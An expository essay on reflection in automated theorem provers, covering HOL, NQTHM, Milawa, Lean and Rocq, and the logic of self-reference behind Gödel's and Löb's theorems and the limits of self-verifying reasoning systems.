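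Boyer and Moore suspected that the same proof might take weeks with a simple proof checker instead of their automatic prover. They also didn't expect user-defined rules to make up for the prover's lack of power. Reflection ensures that a new procedure is sound, but someone still has to think of a useful one.

### The LCF design

Users can also extend a prover without first proving new procedures correct, if each procedure must produce a proof every time it runs. Robin Milner and colleagues built the LCF system on this principle in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Its best-known descendant in 1995 was HOL, which Harrison defends as an alternative to reflection.

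These systems represent theorems as a special data type in the programming language ML. Only the functions for the primitive rules of inference can create an object of this type, and HOL has eight such rules. A user can write a program of any complexity to find a proof, but the program has to call the primitive rules to obtain a theorem. A mistake may make the program fail or prove something other than what its author intended, but it cannot produce a false theorem, so nobody has to prove anything about the program.

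For the formulas with ≡, an LCF programmer would write a procedure that works out which letters to pair off and then generates the derivation from E1, E2 and E3. Critics objected that the procedure has to generate this derivation for every formula. Boyer and Moore write that, however elaborate its new rules, a system like LCF "must plod through proofs at the lowest level". By the 1990s, LCF's design was widely considered too slow for large applications.

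### Harrison's case against reflection

Harrison looked for evidence of this and found that nobody had exhibited a practical theorem whose expansion into primitive steps was infeasible, or a proof procedure that necessarily slowed down by more than a constant factor. In 1994, Rob Arthan had asked whether any natural problems had a tractable decision procedure but no tractable way to find a primitive proof. According to Harrison, no one had answered convincingly.

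The popular examples of reflection do not show a speedup that keeps growing with the size of the problem. Suppose two sums contain the same n terms in different orders. With reflection, one can prove them equal by comparing two collections of terms, instead of rearranging one sum with the laws of addition. The comparison may take a number of operations proportional to n², or to n log n if the terms can be sorted. But a careful program can rearrange the sum in a number of primitive steps that grows at the same rate, and HOL had such a program. The reflective version may therefore be faster, but only by a constant factor.

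Much of the work of finding a proof can be done without HOL's primitive rules. A resolution prover may search through millions of clauses, but the refutation it finds is usually short, and only that refutation has to go through the primitive rules. Similarly, an outside algebra program can factorise a polynomial, and HOL then only has to multiply the factors to check the answer.

Harrison adds that HOL users spent most of their time thinking of proofs, not waiting for the computer. Computers were also getting faster. According to one anecdote, rewriting an expression could take half an hour in very early versions of LCF, whereas in 1995 it rarely took even a second.

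Harrison tested the design on a hard case, binary decision diagrams, a data structure that hardware verifiers use for large Boolean formulas. The diagrams are fast only when parts of them are shared in memory, which suits HOL badly. His HOL version ran about 40 times slower than a direct ML program. Harrison considers this significant but not outrageous for a deliberately difficult example. Arithmetic on large numbers might be worse, since a processor adds two numbers with one instruction, while HOL has to derive the sum.

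A theoretical argument for adding rules is that some provable sentences have only enormous proofs. We can construct such a sentence with Gödel's method of making a sentence refer to itself. Choose a huge number N, and let φ be the sentence "every proof of φ has more than N symbols". If φ were false, it would have a proof with at most N symbols. A system with some arithmetic could verify that this proof exists and thereby refute φ, which it had also proved. So if the system is consistent, φ is true and has no proof of N symbols or fewer.

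Yet φ is provable. Only finitely many texts have at most N symbols, and the system can check one by one that none of them is a proof of φ. That check amounts to a proof of φ, though an impractically long one. Gödel also pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger logic can greatly shorten some proofs, so one might hope that reflection would do the same.

Harrison finds this inconclusive because nobody needs to prove φ. For decades, logicians knew only artificial examples of sentences that arithmetic cannot decide, before they found any that ordinary mathematicians might care about. In 1995 there was no known natural example of a sentence whose proofs are all infeasibly long. If one turned up, adding a single new axiom might be a reasonable response. A system with reflection would also have its own sentences with enormous proofs, and Harrison sees no reason why these should be rarer in practice.

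He is equally unconvinced by Davis and Schwartz's evidence. Nobody would base a general theorem prover on a cut-free logic, and removing a useful rule predictably makes proofs vastly longer. Counting an algebraic calculation as one step also ignores the time it takes.

Harrison concludes that reflection offers a real gain only for intricate programs that depend on arrays and shared memory, which are the hardest to prove correct. NQTHM was the only major prover that had used reflection in practice, and its users seldom did. These arguments put the burden of proof on those who consider reflection necessary. They do not show that expanding proofs always takes little computation, and Harrison limits his conclusions to HOL.

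### Milawa's ladder of checkers

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, provides some of the missing evidence. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe it as a simplified version of ACL2, a later prover in the style of NQTHM. It starts from a small core, or kernel, of 1,700 lines of LISP. About 800 of these define a proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only the primitive rules of the logic. The command *switch* replaces this checker with another one, but only if the user has already proved what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

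```
If the new checker accepts x as a proof of a formula,
then the formula has a Level 1 proof.
```

Level 2, for example, has a rule that derives "B or A" from "A or B". At Level 1 this takes two more steps, the axiom "not A or A" and the cut rule, which combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". If C is A, the result is "B or A".

To justify the new rule, Davis wrote a function that builds these two steps for any A and B, and proved that it always produces a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. Level 2 can then use the rule without running the function. Level 2 has 26 such rules, one of which replaces eight primitive steps. The fidelity proof for Level 2 uses 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, because Level 1 has to check every step of it.

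There are eleven levels. Level 7 can split a problem into cases, Levels 9 and 10 add rewriting, and Level 11 can apply a whole sequence of the prover's methods in a single proof step. The installed checker checks the fidelity proof for the next checker, but each fidelity claim refers to Level 1. If the claims are true, everything that Level 11 accepts has a Level 1 proof, even if that proof is too large to store.

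Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one theorem, which states that Milawa's evaluator for expressions is faithful to the logic. They had the system build and check a proof of it at each level. The sizes below are in LISP pairs, the cells from which LISP makes lists:

| Level | Time to build (seconds) | Size (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed with over 25 GB allocated | – | – |
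| 2 | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | 2,279 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 8 | 27 | 163 |

Between Level 2 and Level 11, the checking time falls from almost nine hours to under three minutes, and the proof shrinks by a factor of about 300. However, Level 5, which is not in the table, took slightly longer than Level 4 to check its proof, because a level's savings depend on how much the proof uses its new rules.

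The proofs for all the levels include 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) reports that checking an earlier version took 13.8 to 31.2 hours on three machines. That much checking would not be worthwhile for one theorem about an evaluator, but it might be for a prover that people use for many large proofs.

The failure at Level 1 is the kind of case Harrison had asked for, but it doesn't refute him, because the same theorem might be manageable in HOL. Milawa has a simple first-order logic and has to store each proof in full. Davis and Myreen point out that proofs in a higher-order logic such as HOL's are likely to be much shorter, and that an LCF system can discard intermediate steps as soon as it has used them. The experiment shows that expansion can become impractical for a real theorem in a real prover, but not that it must in every logic.

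### Proofs that run programs

Reflection became more common in proof assistants whose logics already contain a programming language, such as Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Malecha (2015), in *Extensible Proof Engineering in Intensional Type Theory*, explains that Rocq's logic treats 1 + 1 and 2 as the same expression because running the addition function turns 1 + 1 into 2. The kernel of such a system must be able to run functions to check ordinary proofs, so users can apply reflection without adding a rule to the kernel or otherwise changing it.

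Suppose we want to prove x + (y + z) = (z + x) + y for whole numbers. A reflective proof has the following parts:

1. A data type represents sums as trees. The function *meaning* takes a tree and values for its variables and returns a number, as MEANING does in NQTHM. The function *same* takes two trees and returns "true" if each variable occurs equally often in both.
2. A theorem, proved once, states that if same(s, t) is "true", then s and t have the same meaning for all values of their variables.
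3. A program outside the logic finds trees s and t for the two sides of the equation. Nobody has to trust this program, because the kernel runs *meaning* on the trees and compares the results with the original equation.
4. The proof applies the theorem to s and t. It also has to show that same(s, t) equals "true", for which it offers only the trivial proof that "true" equals "true". The kernel runs *same*, gets "true", and accepts.

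The written proof contains the two trees and a reference to the theorem. It grows with the length of the equation, but not with the number of times one would have to apply the laws of addition. The system runs *same* instead of storing and checking each of those steps.

Malecha used this approach to verify programs. He notes that in recent projects that proved software fully correct, the proofs were often more than five times the size of the software. One reason is that every arithmetic step must be justified in a form that a small trusted checker can follow. Reflection can handle such routine reasoning, but a large verification needs many different procedures, and earlier methods joined their results with low-level proofs. Malecha developed a way to combine verified procedures at a higher level, including a language for building new procedures from existing ones.

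The LCF approach is still used alongside reflection. Rocq's standard procedure for algebraic identities, *ring*, uses reflection. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has a procedure of the same name that instead simplifies both sides of the identity and builds an explicit proof that each simplification is correct.

Other tools, such as Lean's *bv_decide*, combine the two ideas. *bv_decide* proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers. It passes the search to an outside solver, which returns a record of its reasoning, and a checker verified in Lean then checks that record. This follows Harrison's advice to separate search from inference, but it uses reflection to check the record, which he would have expanded into primitive steps.

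### The code that actually runs

A correctness theorem is about a function defined in a logic, so it justifies a program's answer only if the program computes that function. For example, adding 1 to a number in the logic always gives a larger number. But whole numbers had a maximum size in INTERLISP, the dialect of LISP that NQTHM used, and a sum that exceeded it wrapped round to a wrong value without warning.

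Boyer and Moore dealt with this by having their translated programs use a special addition function that stopped with an error instead. They also proved by hand that their translation from logic to INTERLISP was correct. Harrison considers their approach careful but informal, and says that every existing use of reflection relied on a similar step without complete formal justification.

The obvious remedy is to verify the program itself, using a formal description of the programming language, but in 1995 few languages had a suitable one. Arrays and pointers made such proofs much harder, and Harrison thought that the procedures most worth adding would use these features. He describes a more modest proposal by Konrad Slind for HOL. One would prove that a fast program always gives the same result as a slow LCF procedure, which is safe by construction, instead of proving that the program is correct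 in every respect.

Davis and Schwartz had suggested including the computer in the theory through an axiom describing what a given machine outputs for a given program and input. Before relying on a program that evaluates sentences, the user would prove that whenever the machine outputs "true" for a sentence, the sentence is true. The axiom would still be an assumption, because no proof can establish that a particular physical machine obeys it.

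Lean lets users choose how much software to trust. Its *decide* command has the kernel evaluate a procedure, which can be slow. The *native_decide* command compiles the procedure and runs the machine code, which is usually much faster, but the user must then trust the compiler too. Lean records this added trust as an extra axiom on which the theorem depends.

Milawa's logic and programming language were designed to match, so nearly every function defined in the logic has a direct LISP counterpart. One exception is the function Milawa uses to express "this formula has a proof", which picks out a proof if there is one. Its definition is legitimate in the logic but gives no method for computing the function, so the LISP version stops with an error.

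Davis and Myreen also wrote a LISP system, Jitawa, to run Milawa, and verified its 8,200 machine instructions against a model of the processor. This verification and their proof that the kernel is sound together connect the logic to the machine code. Verifying Milawa's whole series of proof checkers takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a leading Common Lisp system. A few hundred lines of unverified code start the program and handle its input and output, and the proof assumes that the processor behaves like the model.

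## What a system cannot prove about its own provability

Computational reflection still leaves a system relying on assumptions it has not proved. The downward reflection rule is safe only if the system is 1-consistent, and Milawa's eleven levels are only as sound as the first. A system that defines its own proofs can state such assumptions, but Gödel's and Löb's theorems show that in general it can't prove them.

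### A sentence about its own derivation

Kowalski approaches these limits through a language that contains a definition, Pr, of its own provability. One sentence of the language is

```
D:   not Demonstrate(Pr', D')
```

where Pr' is the name of Pr and D' is the name of D. D therefore means that D has no derivation from Pr. It is the formal version of "This sentence is unprovable".

A sentence cannot contain a symbol-by-symbol description of itself, since the description would be longer than the sentence. One way round this is to use a bare constant as the name, like F1 in the example of the fallible Greek, and to describe the sentence in separate clauses. Gödel's way, known as diagonalisation, needs no new constant. Suppose v names a formula with one variable left open, and let diag(v) be the name of the sentence that results from putting v itself in the open place. Now take the formula

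```
not Demonstrate(Pr', diag(v))
```

and let n be its name. Putting n in place of v gives the sentence "not Demonstrate(Pr', diag(n))". By the definition of diag, diag(n) is the name of precisely this sentence, so the sentence is D. The construction works for any property that the language can express. It always gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that this sentence has the property.

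Gödel had to do all this with numbers. His 1931 paper needed a chain of 46 definitions, which amount to a proof checker programmed in arithmetic, as Oberhoff explains in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024). Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, joked that Gödel "should just have thought up Lisp". Kowalski likewise finds the proof simpler for provability than for arithmetic, because Demonstrate handles sentences directly.

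If Pr is consistent and represents provability correctly, then it proves neither D nor the denial of D:

1. **Suppose D has a derivation from Pr.** By correct representability, Demonstrate(Pr', D') has one too. This is the denial of D, so Pr is inconsistent.
2. **Suppose Demonstrate(Pr', D') has a derivation from Pr.** By correct representability, so does D. Again Pr proves both D and its denial, so it is inconsistent.

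This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for the combined language. D is also true, because it states that it has no derivation, and it has none.

The argument that D cannot be proved requires only that the system proves Pr of every provable sentence. The argument that D cannot be refuted requires that the system proves Pr only of provable sentences, which consistency does not guarantee. The earlier system T is a counterexample, since it is consistent but proves that T proves a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, T also proves that T proves its own version of D, and so refutes that sentence while remaining consistent. Kowalski excludes such cases by assuming correct representability, and in arithmetic, assuming 1-consistency excludes them.

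When the definition consists of Horn clauses like D1 and D2, D has no derivation simply because such clauses never imply a negation. The argument also covers richer definitions that do imply some negations, such as those with "only if" halves or axioms for arithmetic, as long as Pr' names the richer definition.

The theorem is always about a particular system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not show that any truth is unprovable in an absolute sense. If we add D to the system as an axiom, the new system proves D in one line, but it has a new definition of provability and therefore a new sentence that it cannot decide. Some systems are complete, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, but that theory is too weak to describe its own proofs.

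### What the machine does with D

Suppose we give a machine the goal Demonstrate(Pr', D'), where D is the sentence "not Demonstrate(Pr', D')". Let Pr include its "only if" halves, so that a search ending in failure proves the negation of the goal. The search cannot succeed, because success would prove the denial of D. It cannot fail after finitely many steps either, because failure would prove D. The machine therefore searches forever. Kowalski observes that D is then a true statement about the machine's inability to solve the problem.

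A programmer might add a test that recognises this endless search and reports failure. But if the machine can treat that report as a proof, the test becomes part of the proof procedure. A correct definition of the new procedure differs from Pr and has its own version of D, on which the new machine also runs forever.

### Three conditions on provability

D is only one, rather artificial, sentence. To find out more generally what a system can prove about its own provability, we need to know which basic facts about it the system can prove. From here on, S is a consistent system that can define its own proofs, and □P is short for the sentence of S that means "S proves P". This sentence contains the name of P. The arrow → means "if ... then".

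In 1955 Löb isolated three facts that are enough for the main results. They are now called the derivability conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them in essentially this form:

```
C1   If S proves P, then S proves □P.
C2   S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
C3   S proves □P → □□P.
```

- C1 is the upward reflection rule.
- C2 means that if P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q. To get a proof of Q, one writes the two proofs one after the other and adds a last line. S can prove that this always works.
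- C3 is C1 stated inside S. It means that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. Harrison considers C2 routine and C3 a bit harder. For C1, S only has to check one given proof, but for C3 it has to prove that the check would succeed for every proof.

Correct representability guarantees only C1. The other two conditions are claims about all proofs. Proving such claims normally requires induction, which clauses like D1 and D2 do not include. The same difference appears in arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first incompleteness theorem already holds for Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction. Oberhoff notes that this system is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x. The standard proofs of the second theorem need some induction, and Peano arithmetic, the usual formal theory of the whole numbers, has more than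 they need.

If S proves P → Q, then by C1 it proves □(P → Q), and therefore by C2 it proves □P → □Q.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence. Diagonalisation also gives a sentence H that S proves equivalent to □H, so H means that H is provable. If S proves H, then H is true, and if S does not prove H, then H is false. Neither answer leads to a contradiction, so it is not obvious which is right. Löb showed that S does prove H. This follows from a more general result, now called Löb's theorem:

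```
If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.
```

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general form to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

The proof uses a sentence K that S proves equivalent to "if K is provable, then P". Diagonalisation supplies it. Assume that S proves □P → P. Then S proves each of these lines:

```
 1   K ↔ (□K → P)                 construction of K
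 2   K → (□K → P)                 one half of line 1
 3   □K → □(□K → P)               from 2, by C1 and C2
 4   □(□K → P) → (□□K → □P)       C2
 5   □K → (□□K → □P)              from 3 and 4
 6   □K → □□K                     C3
 7   □K → □P                      from 5 and 6
 8   □P → P                       the assumption
 9   □K → P                       from 7 and 8
10   K                            from 9, by the other half of 1
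11   □K                           from 10, by C1
12   P                            from 9 and 11
```

Harrison describes Löb's proof as a formal version of a paradox about Santa Claus. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

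If "provable" replaces "true", assuming that K is provable leads only to the conclusion that P is provable (line 7). S needs the assumption in line 8 to get from there to P, so without that assumption there is no paradox.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. S proves that H and □H are equivalent, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it also proves H.

### Why S cannot prove that it is consistent

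Let P in Löb's theorem be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because S refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the usual way to state in S that S is consistent. If S proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem S would prove 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same substitution, 0 = 1 for P, shows how the theorem is related to D. It makes K equivalent to "if K is provable, then 0 = 1", or more simply to "K is not provable", so K is the counterpart of D for S. Line 7, which does not depend on the assumption, now means that if K is provable, so is a contradiction. This is the argument against a proof of D, carried out inside S. Conversely, if S proves a contradiction, it proves everything, including K. S can therefore prove that K, which is Gödel's sentence,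 is equivalent to the statement that S is consistent.

Gödel announced his first theorem in September 1930 at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann was in the audience, and in November he wrote to Gödel that he had discovered that the unprovability of consistency follows from the theorem.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves □P → P, and let S+ be S with the extra axiom "not P". S+ proves that P is not provable in S. But adding "not P" to S leads to a contradiction only if S proves P, and S+ can prove this too. S+ therefore proves that S+ is consistent. By the second theorem, S+ must be inconsistent, which means that S proves P.

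The practical loss is smaller than it may seem. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. A proof in S of its own consistency would therefore give anyone who doubted S no reason to trust it. The theorem does not rule out convincing arguments for the consistency of S by other means.

### The reflection schema

Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. Ideally, S would also prove that everything it proves is true. No single sentence in the language of S can express this, because by Tarski's theorem that language has no truth predicate for its own sentences. The nearest substitute is the reflection schema, the collection of all sentences □P → P.

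By Löb's theorem, S proves □P → P only if it also proves P. In those cases the conditional adds nothing, since it follows from P alone. A consistent system therefore cannot prove every instance of this schema for its own provability predicate.

One example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot even prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", although this conditional is true. Peano arithmetic proves the corresponding conditional for 2 + 2 = 4 only because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

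The restriction matters to a reasoning system before a search for a proof, but not after it. Suppose a machine based on S is about to search for a proof of P. It cannot in general prove beforehand that P holds if the search succeeds. If it then finds a proof, it has P as a theorem and no longer needs the conditional.

The downward reflection rule lets S infer P only after S has proved □P, so it may not add any theorems to S. The reflection schema, □P → P, always adds new theorems, including the statement that S is consistent.

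### A tower of provability predicates

When a system adopts the downward rule, □ still covers only proofs that don't use the rule. By Löb's theorem, no single predicate can both satisfy the derivability conditions and cover all proofs, including those that apply the rule to that predicate.

Suppose □ were such a predicate. Given a proof of □P, one more line, an application of the rule, would turn it into a proof of P. The system could prove this general fact about its own proofs:

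```
□□P → □P
```

If Q stands for □P, this is □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, the system proves Q, which is □P. The downward rule then gives P. Since P can be any sentence, the system is inconsistent.

To reason about proofs that use the rule, we therefore need a series of predicates:

```
□0P   P has a proof without the reflection rule
□1P   P has a proof that may also pass from □0Q to Q
□2P   P has a proof that may also pass from □0Q or □1Q to Q
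```

S can prove □1□0P → □1P. A proof that applies the rule to □1 needs □2 to describe it, and so on without end. Harrison explains that 1-consistency ensures that the new notion of proof gives the same theorems as the old one, but the system cannot be expected to show this itself.

To see why, suppose S proves □1P → □0P for every P. Every ordinary proof is also a proof in the extended sense, so S proves □0□0P → □1□0P. The rule gives □1□0P → □1P, and the supposition gives □1P → □0P. S therefore proves □0□0P → □0P, and by Löb's theorem it proves □0P. If P is 0 = 1, S has proved that it is inconsistent, so it is not 1-consistent.

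Researchers working on Nuprl, a theorem prover for constructive mathematics, tried two ways of organising the tower. A 1986 design has an infinite sequence of logics, and the reflection rule connects provability as defined in each logic with the logic below it. For many purposes, one can use "provable at some level" as the ordinary notion of provability. A 1990 design has one logic but numbers every use of the rule. The proof described by a use numbered 5 can contain only uses with lower numbers. This version adds no theorems, although the logic cannot prove this. Harrison knew of no practical applications of either design.

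Davis and Schwartz's extensible checker has a similar tower, because it redefines proof whenever it accepts a new rule. Milawa avoids a tower by stating all its fidelity claims in terms of Level 1 proofs, so a single predicate is enough for all eleven levels.

### How the predicate is written

So far, □P has directly expressed that P has a proof. Other predicates hold of exactly the same sentences, and some of them make "consistency" trivial to prove. Andrzej Mostowski gave a simple example, in which P counts as provable if it has a proof that is not a proof of 0 = 1. If S is consistent, 0 = 1 has no proof, so the extra condition excludes nothing and the same sentences count as provable. But a proof of 0 = 1 can never meet that condition, so S easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense.

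In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser introduced a less obvious provability predicate to strengthen Gödel's first theorem, so that guaranteeing an undecidable sentence would require only consistency rather than 1-consistency. In Rosser's sense, P is provable if some number codes a proof of P and no smaller number codes a proof of "not P". In a consistent system, a sentence with a proof has no refutation, so Rosser's predicate picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one. Applying diagonalisation to it gives a sentence that a consistent system can neither prove nor refute.

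Suppose S has a proof of "0 is not 1" with the code 5,000. S can then show that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense:

- A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above 5,000 would not count, because the refutation with the code 5,000 comes first.
- The other candidates are the numbers from 0 to 5,000. S can check them individually, and since S is in fact consistent, none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

According to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), even Robinson arithmetic proves the corresponding statement about itself. This does not contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because S has proved only that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before the first refutation of it. That could also be true of an inconsistent system whose first proof of 0 = 1 came after the first refutation.

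Since Rosser's "consistency" is provable, Löb's theorem implies that the predicate cannot satisfy all three derivability conditions. C2 is the more natural one to fail. Suppose P → Q and P both have proofs that come before any refutation. Joining these proofs gives a proof of Q with a larger code, and a refutation of Q might have a smaller code than this new proof. If S is consistent, there is no such refutation, but S would have to prove that there is none to prove C2.

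Whether a Rosser predicate satisfies C2 or C3 depends on how one codes and orders proofs. Kurahashi (2019) surveys the possibilities in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*. Some Rosser predicates satisfy C2, some satisfy C3, and some satisfy neither, but none satisfies both. Kurahashi also discusses Mostowski's predicate and one by Solomon Feferman that changes how the axioms are described. Roughly, Feferman's description counts an axiom only if it is consistent with the axioms before it in a list. All the axioms of Peano arithmetic pass this test, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each axiom individually, but it cannot prove the general statement that all of them pass.

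| Predicate | P counts as provable if | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's | there is a proof of P | nothing |
| Mostowski's | there is a proof of P that is not a proof of 0 = 1 | C2 |
| Feferman's | there is a proof of P from axioms that pass the consistency test | C3 |
| Rosser's | there is a proof of P with no earlier proof of "not P" | C2, C3 or both |

Whether S can prove its own consistency can also depend on how consistency is stated. One can state that 0 = 1 is not provable or, for each sentence P, that P and "not P" are not both provable. The choice makes no difference for Gödel's predicate, but it can for others. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) mentions a Rosser predicate that satisfies C3 and a weakened form of C2, by which S proves □P → □Q whenever it proves P → Q. With such a predicate, S still proves that 0 = 1 is not provable, but Kurahashi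 proves that for some P, S cannot prove that P and "not P" are not both provable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the second theorem, unlike the first, requires a predicate that expresses provability in a suitable way, not just one that picks out the right sentences. Georg Kreisel made the same point about Henkin's question in 1953, when he showed that a sentence equivalent to its own provability can be provable or refutable, depending on the predicate.

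A designer could therefore give a reasoning system Rosser's predicate and let it prove its own "consistency", but that proof would give no new reason to believe that the system's ordinary proofs never lead to a contradiction. The system would also lose some ability to reason about its proofs. Without C2, it could not in general infer from the provability of P → Q and P that Q is provable. A planner that combines earlier results makes this inference constantly.

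### Does this rule out self-improvement?

A system can justify a change to its own reasoning even if it cannot prove that this reasoning is sound. Most of the methods described so far show this, because they never use the reflection schema.

A system can run a proof procedure without proving any theorem about it. When S proves P, it can use P at once. S can also still simulate the procedure, because it can always verify a derivation that exists. The solver that at first could not find the path from a to c found it by running clauses with a step limit, without having to prove that the clauses describe a sound procedure. Someone who relies on the solver's answers may still want such a proof.

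Verified rules come closer to the limit, because the system has to prove something general about a new procedure. Milawa's fidelity claims stay within the limit, because they conclude only that P has a Level 1 proof, which is □P. Since the new checker can handle everything that Level 1 proves, the stronger claim "if the new checker accepts a proof of P, then P" would yield the reflection schema for Level 1, which Löb's theorem rules out.

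Let DP be a procedure that always halts and accepts only theorems, such as the even-number test for formulas with "if and only if". Then S can prove "if DP accepts P, then P" for every particular P. If DP accepts P, then P is a theorem and the conditional follows. If DP rejects P, S can verify the rejection, and the conditional follows because its condition is false. This argument does not work for "if □P, then P", because S has no general way to verify that a sentence has no proof.

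A system can thus become much faster, search more cleverly and accept new rules, and it can prove that any sentence it proves after these changes was already provable under the old rules. But these guarantees are relative to the old rules and do not reveal faults in them.

The theorems do restrict a system that extends itself to prove more than before. Suppose S can add "S is consistent" as a new axiom. If S is sound, the axiom is true and the new system is sound and stronger. S can add this axiom but cannot prove it. S also cannot refute the opposite axiom, "S is inconsistent", and adding that one would produce the unsound system T.

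## When the predicate is read as truth, knowledge or belief

A reasoning program often needs to record more than what it can prove, for example that a sentence in its database is true, that a user knows a password, or that another program has a false belief. The obvious method is to keep the names of sentences and replace Kowalski's predicate Demonstrate with True, Know or Bel, as in True(P'). But people expect more of truth and knowledge than of provability, such as that whatever an agent knows is true. Some of these expectations lead to contradictions in a language with self-referential sentences.

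### Tarski's theorem

A predicate that means "is true" should satisfy the truth schema for every sentence P of the language:

```
True(P') ↔ P
```

When the predicate is read as truth, the schema is True(P') ↔ P, where P' is the name of the sentence P. For example, "Socrates is mortal" is true exactly when Socrates is mortal. Matthews (1992), in *Reflection in Logical Systems*, derives a contradiction in one step. Diagonalisation gives a liar sentence L for which L ↔ not True(L'). The schema for L is True(L') ↔ L, so L is true exactly when it is not true.

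The argument works for any formula in place of True. If some formula of arithmetic held of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, every instance of the schema would be true, and true sentences cannot contradict each other. So no such formula exists, which is Tarski's undefinability theorem.

### Montague's theorem

Knowledge looks safer than truth because it needs only half of the schema. Whatever an agent knows is true, but there are many truths that it does not know. Philosophers call knowledge factive for this reason. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that even this half causes trouble. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments*, states the premises as four schemes. They appear here with Know as the predicate and with quotation marks for the names of longer sentences:

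```
M1   Know(P') → P
M2   Know("Know(P') → P")
M3   Know("P → Q") → (Know(P') → Know(Q'))
M4   Know(P'), if P is a theorem of arithmetic
```

M1 is factivity, and M2 means that the agent knows every instance of M1. By M3, the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows by "if ... then". M4 gives it all of elementary arithmetic, including the logical truths. Diagonalisation supplies a sentence R that means "the agent does not know this sentence", and the contradiction follows:

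```
1   R ↔ not Know(R')                construction of R
2   (Know(R') → R) → R              from 1
3   Know("(Know(R') → R) → R")      from 2, by M4
4   Know("Know(R') → R")            M2
5   Know(R')                        from 3 and 4, by M3
6   R                               from 5, by M1
7   not Know(R')                    from 6 and 1
```

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Line 2 holds because if R were false, line 1 would imply Know(R'), and Know(R') → R would then make R true. Informally, if the agent knew R, R would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know R, which makes R true. But the agent knows every premise of this argument, so it can make the same argument and come to know R.

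Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a shorter version with only two assumptions, M1 and a rule that the agent knows everything the theory proves. M1 and line 1 imply that the agent does not know R, and hence R. Since the theory has proved R, the rule implies that the agent knows R. This version does not require the agent to draw conclusions of its own.

Replacing knowledge with belief removes M1, since beliefs can be false, but it doesn't remove the problem. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an agent believes every sentence if M2, M3 and M4 hold for Bel and, whenever the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Lines 1 to 5 do not use M1, so the agent believes R, and therefore believes that it believes R. But from R and line 1 it also concludes that it does not believe R. Since its beliefs include a contradiction and all the logical truths,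 it believes every sentence. The theory that describes the agent is still consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if we add that the agent never believes a contradiction.

### Why Demonstrate escapes

Demonstrate satisfies the counterparts of M3 and M4 if its definition is rich enough for reasoning about all proofs. If we read Know as Demonstrate, R becomes Kowalski's D, a sentence meaning that D itself has no derivation. Lines 1 to 3 still hold, but lines 4 and 6 depend on M2 and M1. M1 becomes the reflection schema, and M2 becomes the claim that the system proves this schema. Neither follows from the definition of Demonstrate, so D is merely undecidable.

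Matthews calls a predicate reflective if M1 is true of it for every sentence. A predicate that holds of nothing is reflective but useless, and a perfect truth predicate would be reflective but cannot exist. Provability in a sound system avoids both problems. It is reflective, although by Löb's theorem the system can prove an instance of M1 only if it already proves P. Provability is definable, unlike truth, because a proof is a finite object that a program can check. A sentence about all numbers can be true without any finite calculation that shows it.

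If the system is sound, we could add M1 for Demonstrate as an axiom without causing a contradiction, but Demonstrate would still cover only proofs that don't use that axiom. Perlis describes the same effect in an agent that learns how its own reasoning works. The agent gains an accurate picture of itself as it was before it learned this.

### Levels of language

Tarski's remedy was to separate the languages. True₁ applies to sentences without any truth predicate, True₂ to sentences that may also contain True₁, and so on. This removes the liar sentence, because True₁ does not apply to sentences that contain True₁. Knowledge and belief predicates can have levels too. The levels add little difficulty when they are clear in advance, as they usually are with FOL's META and the theory below it.

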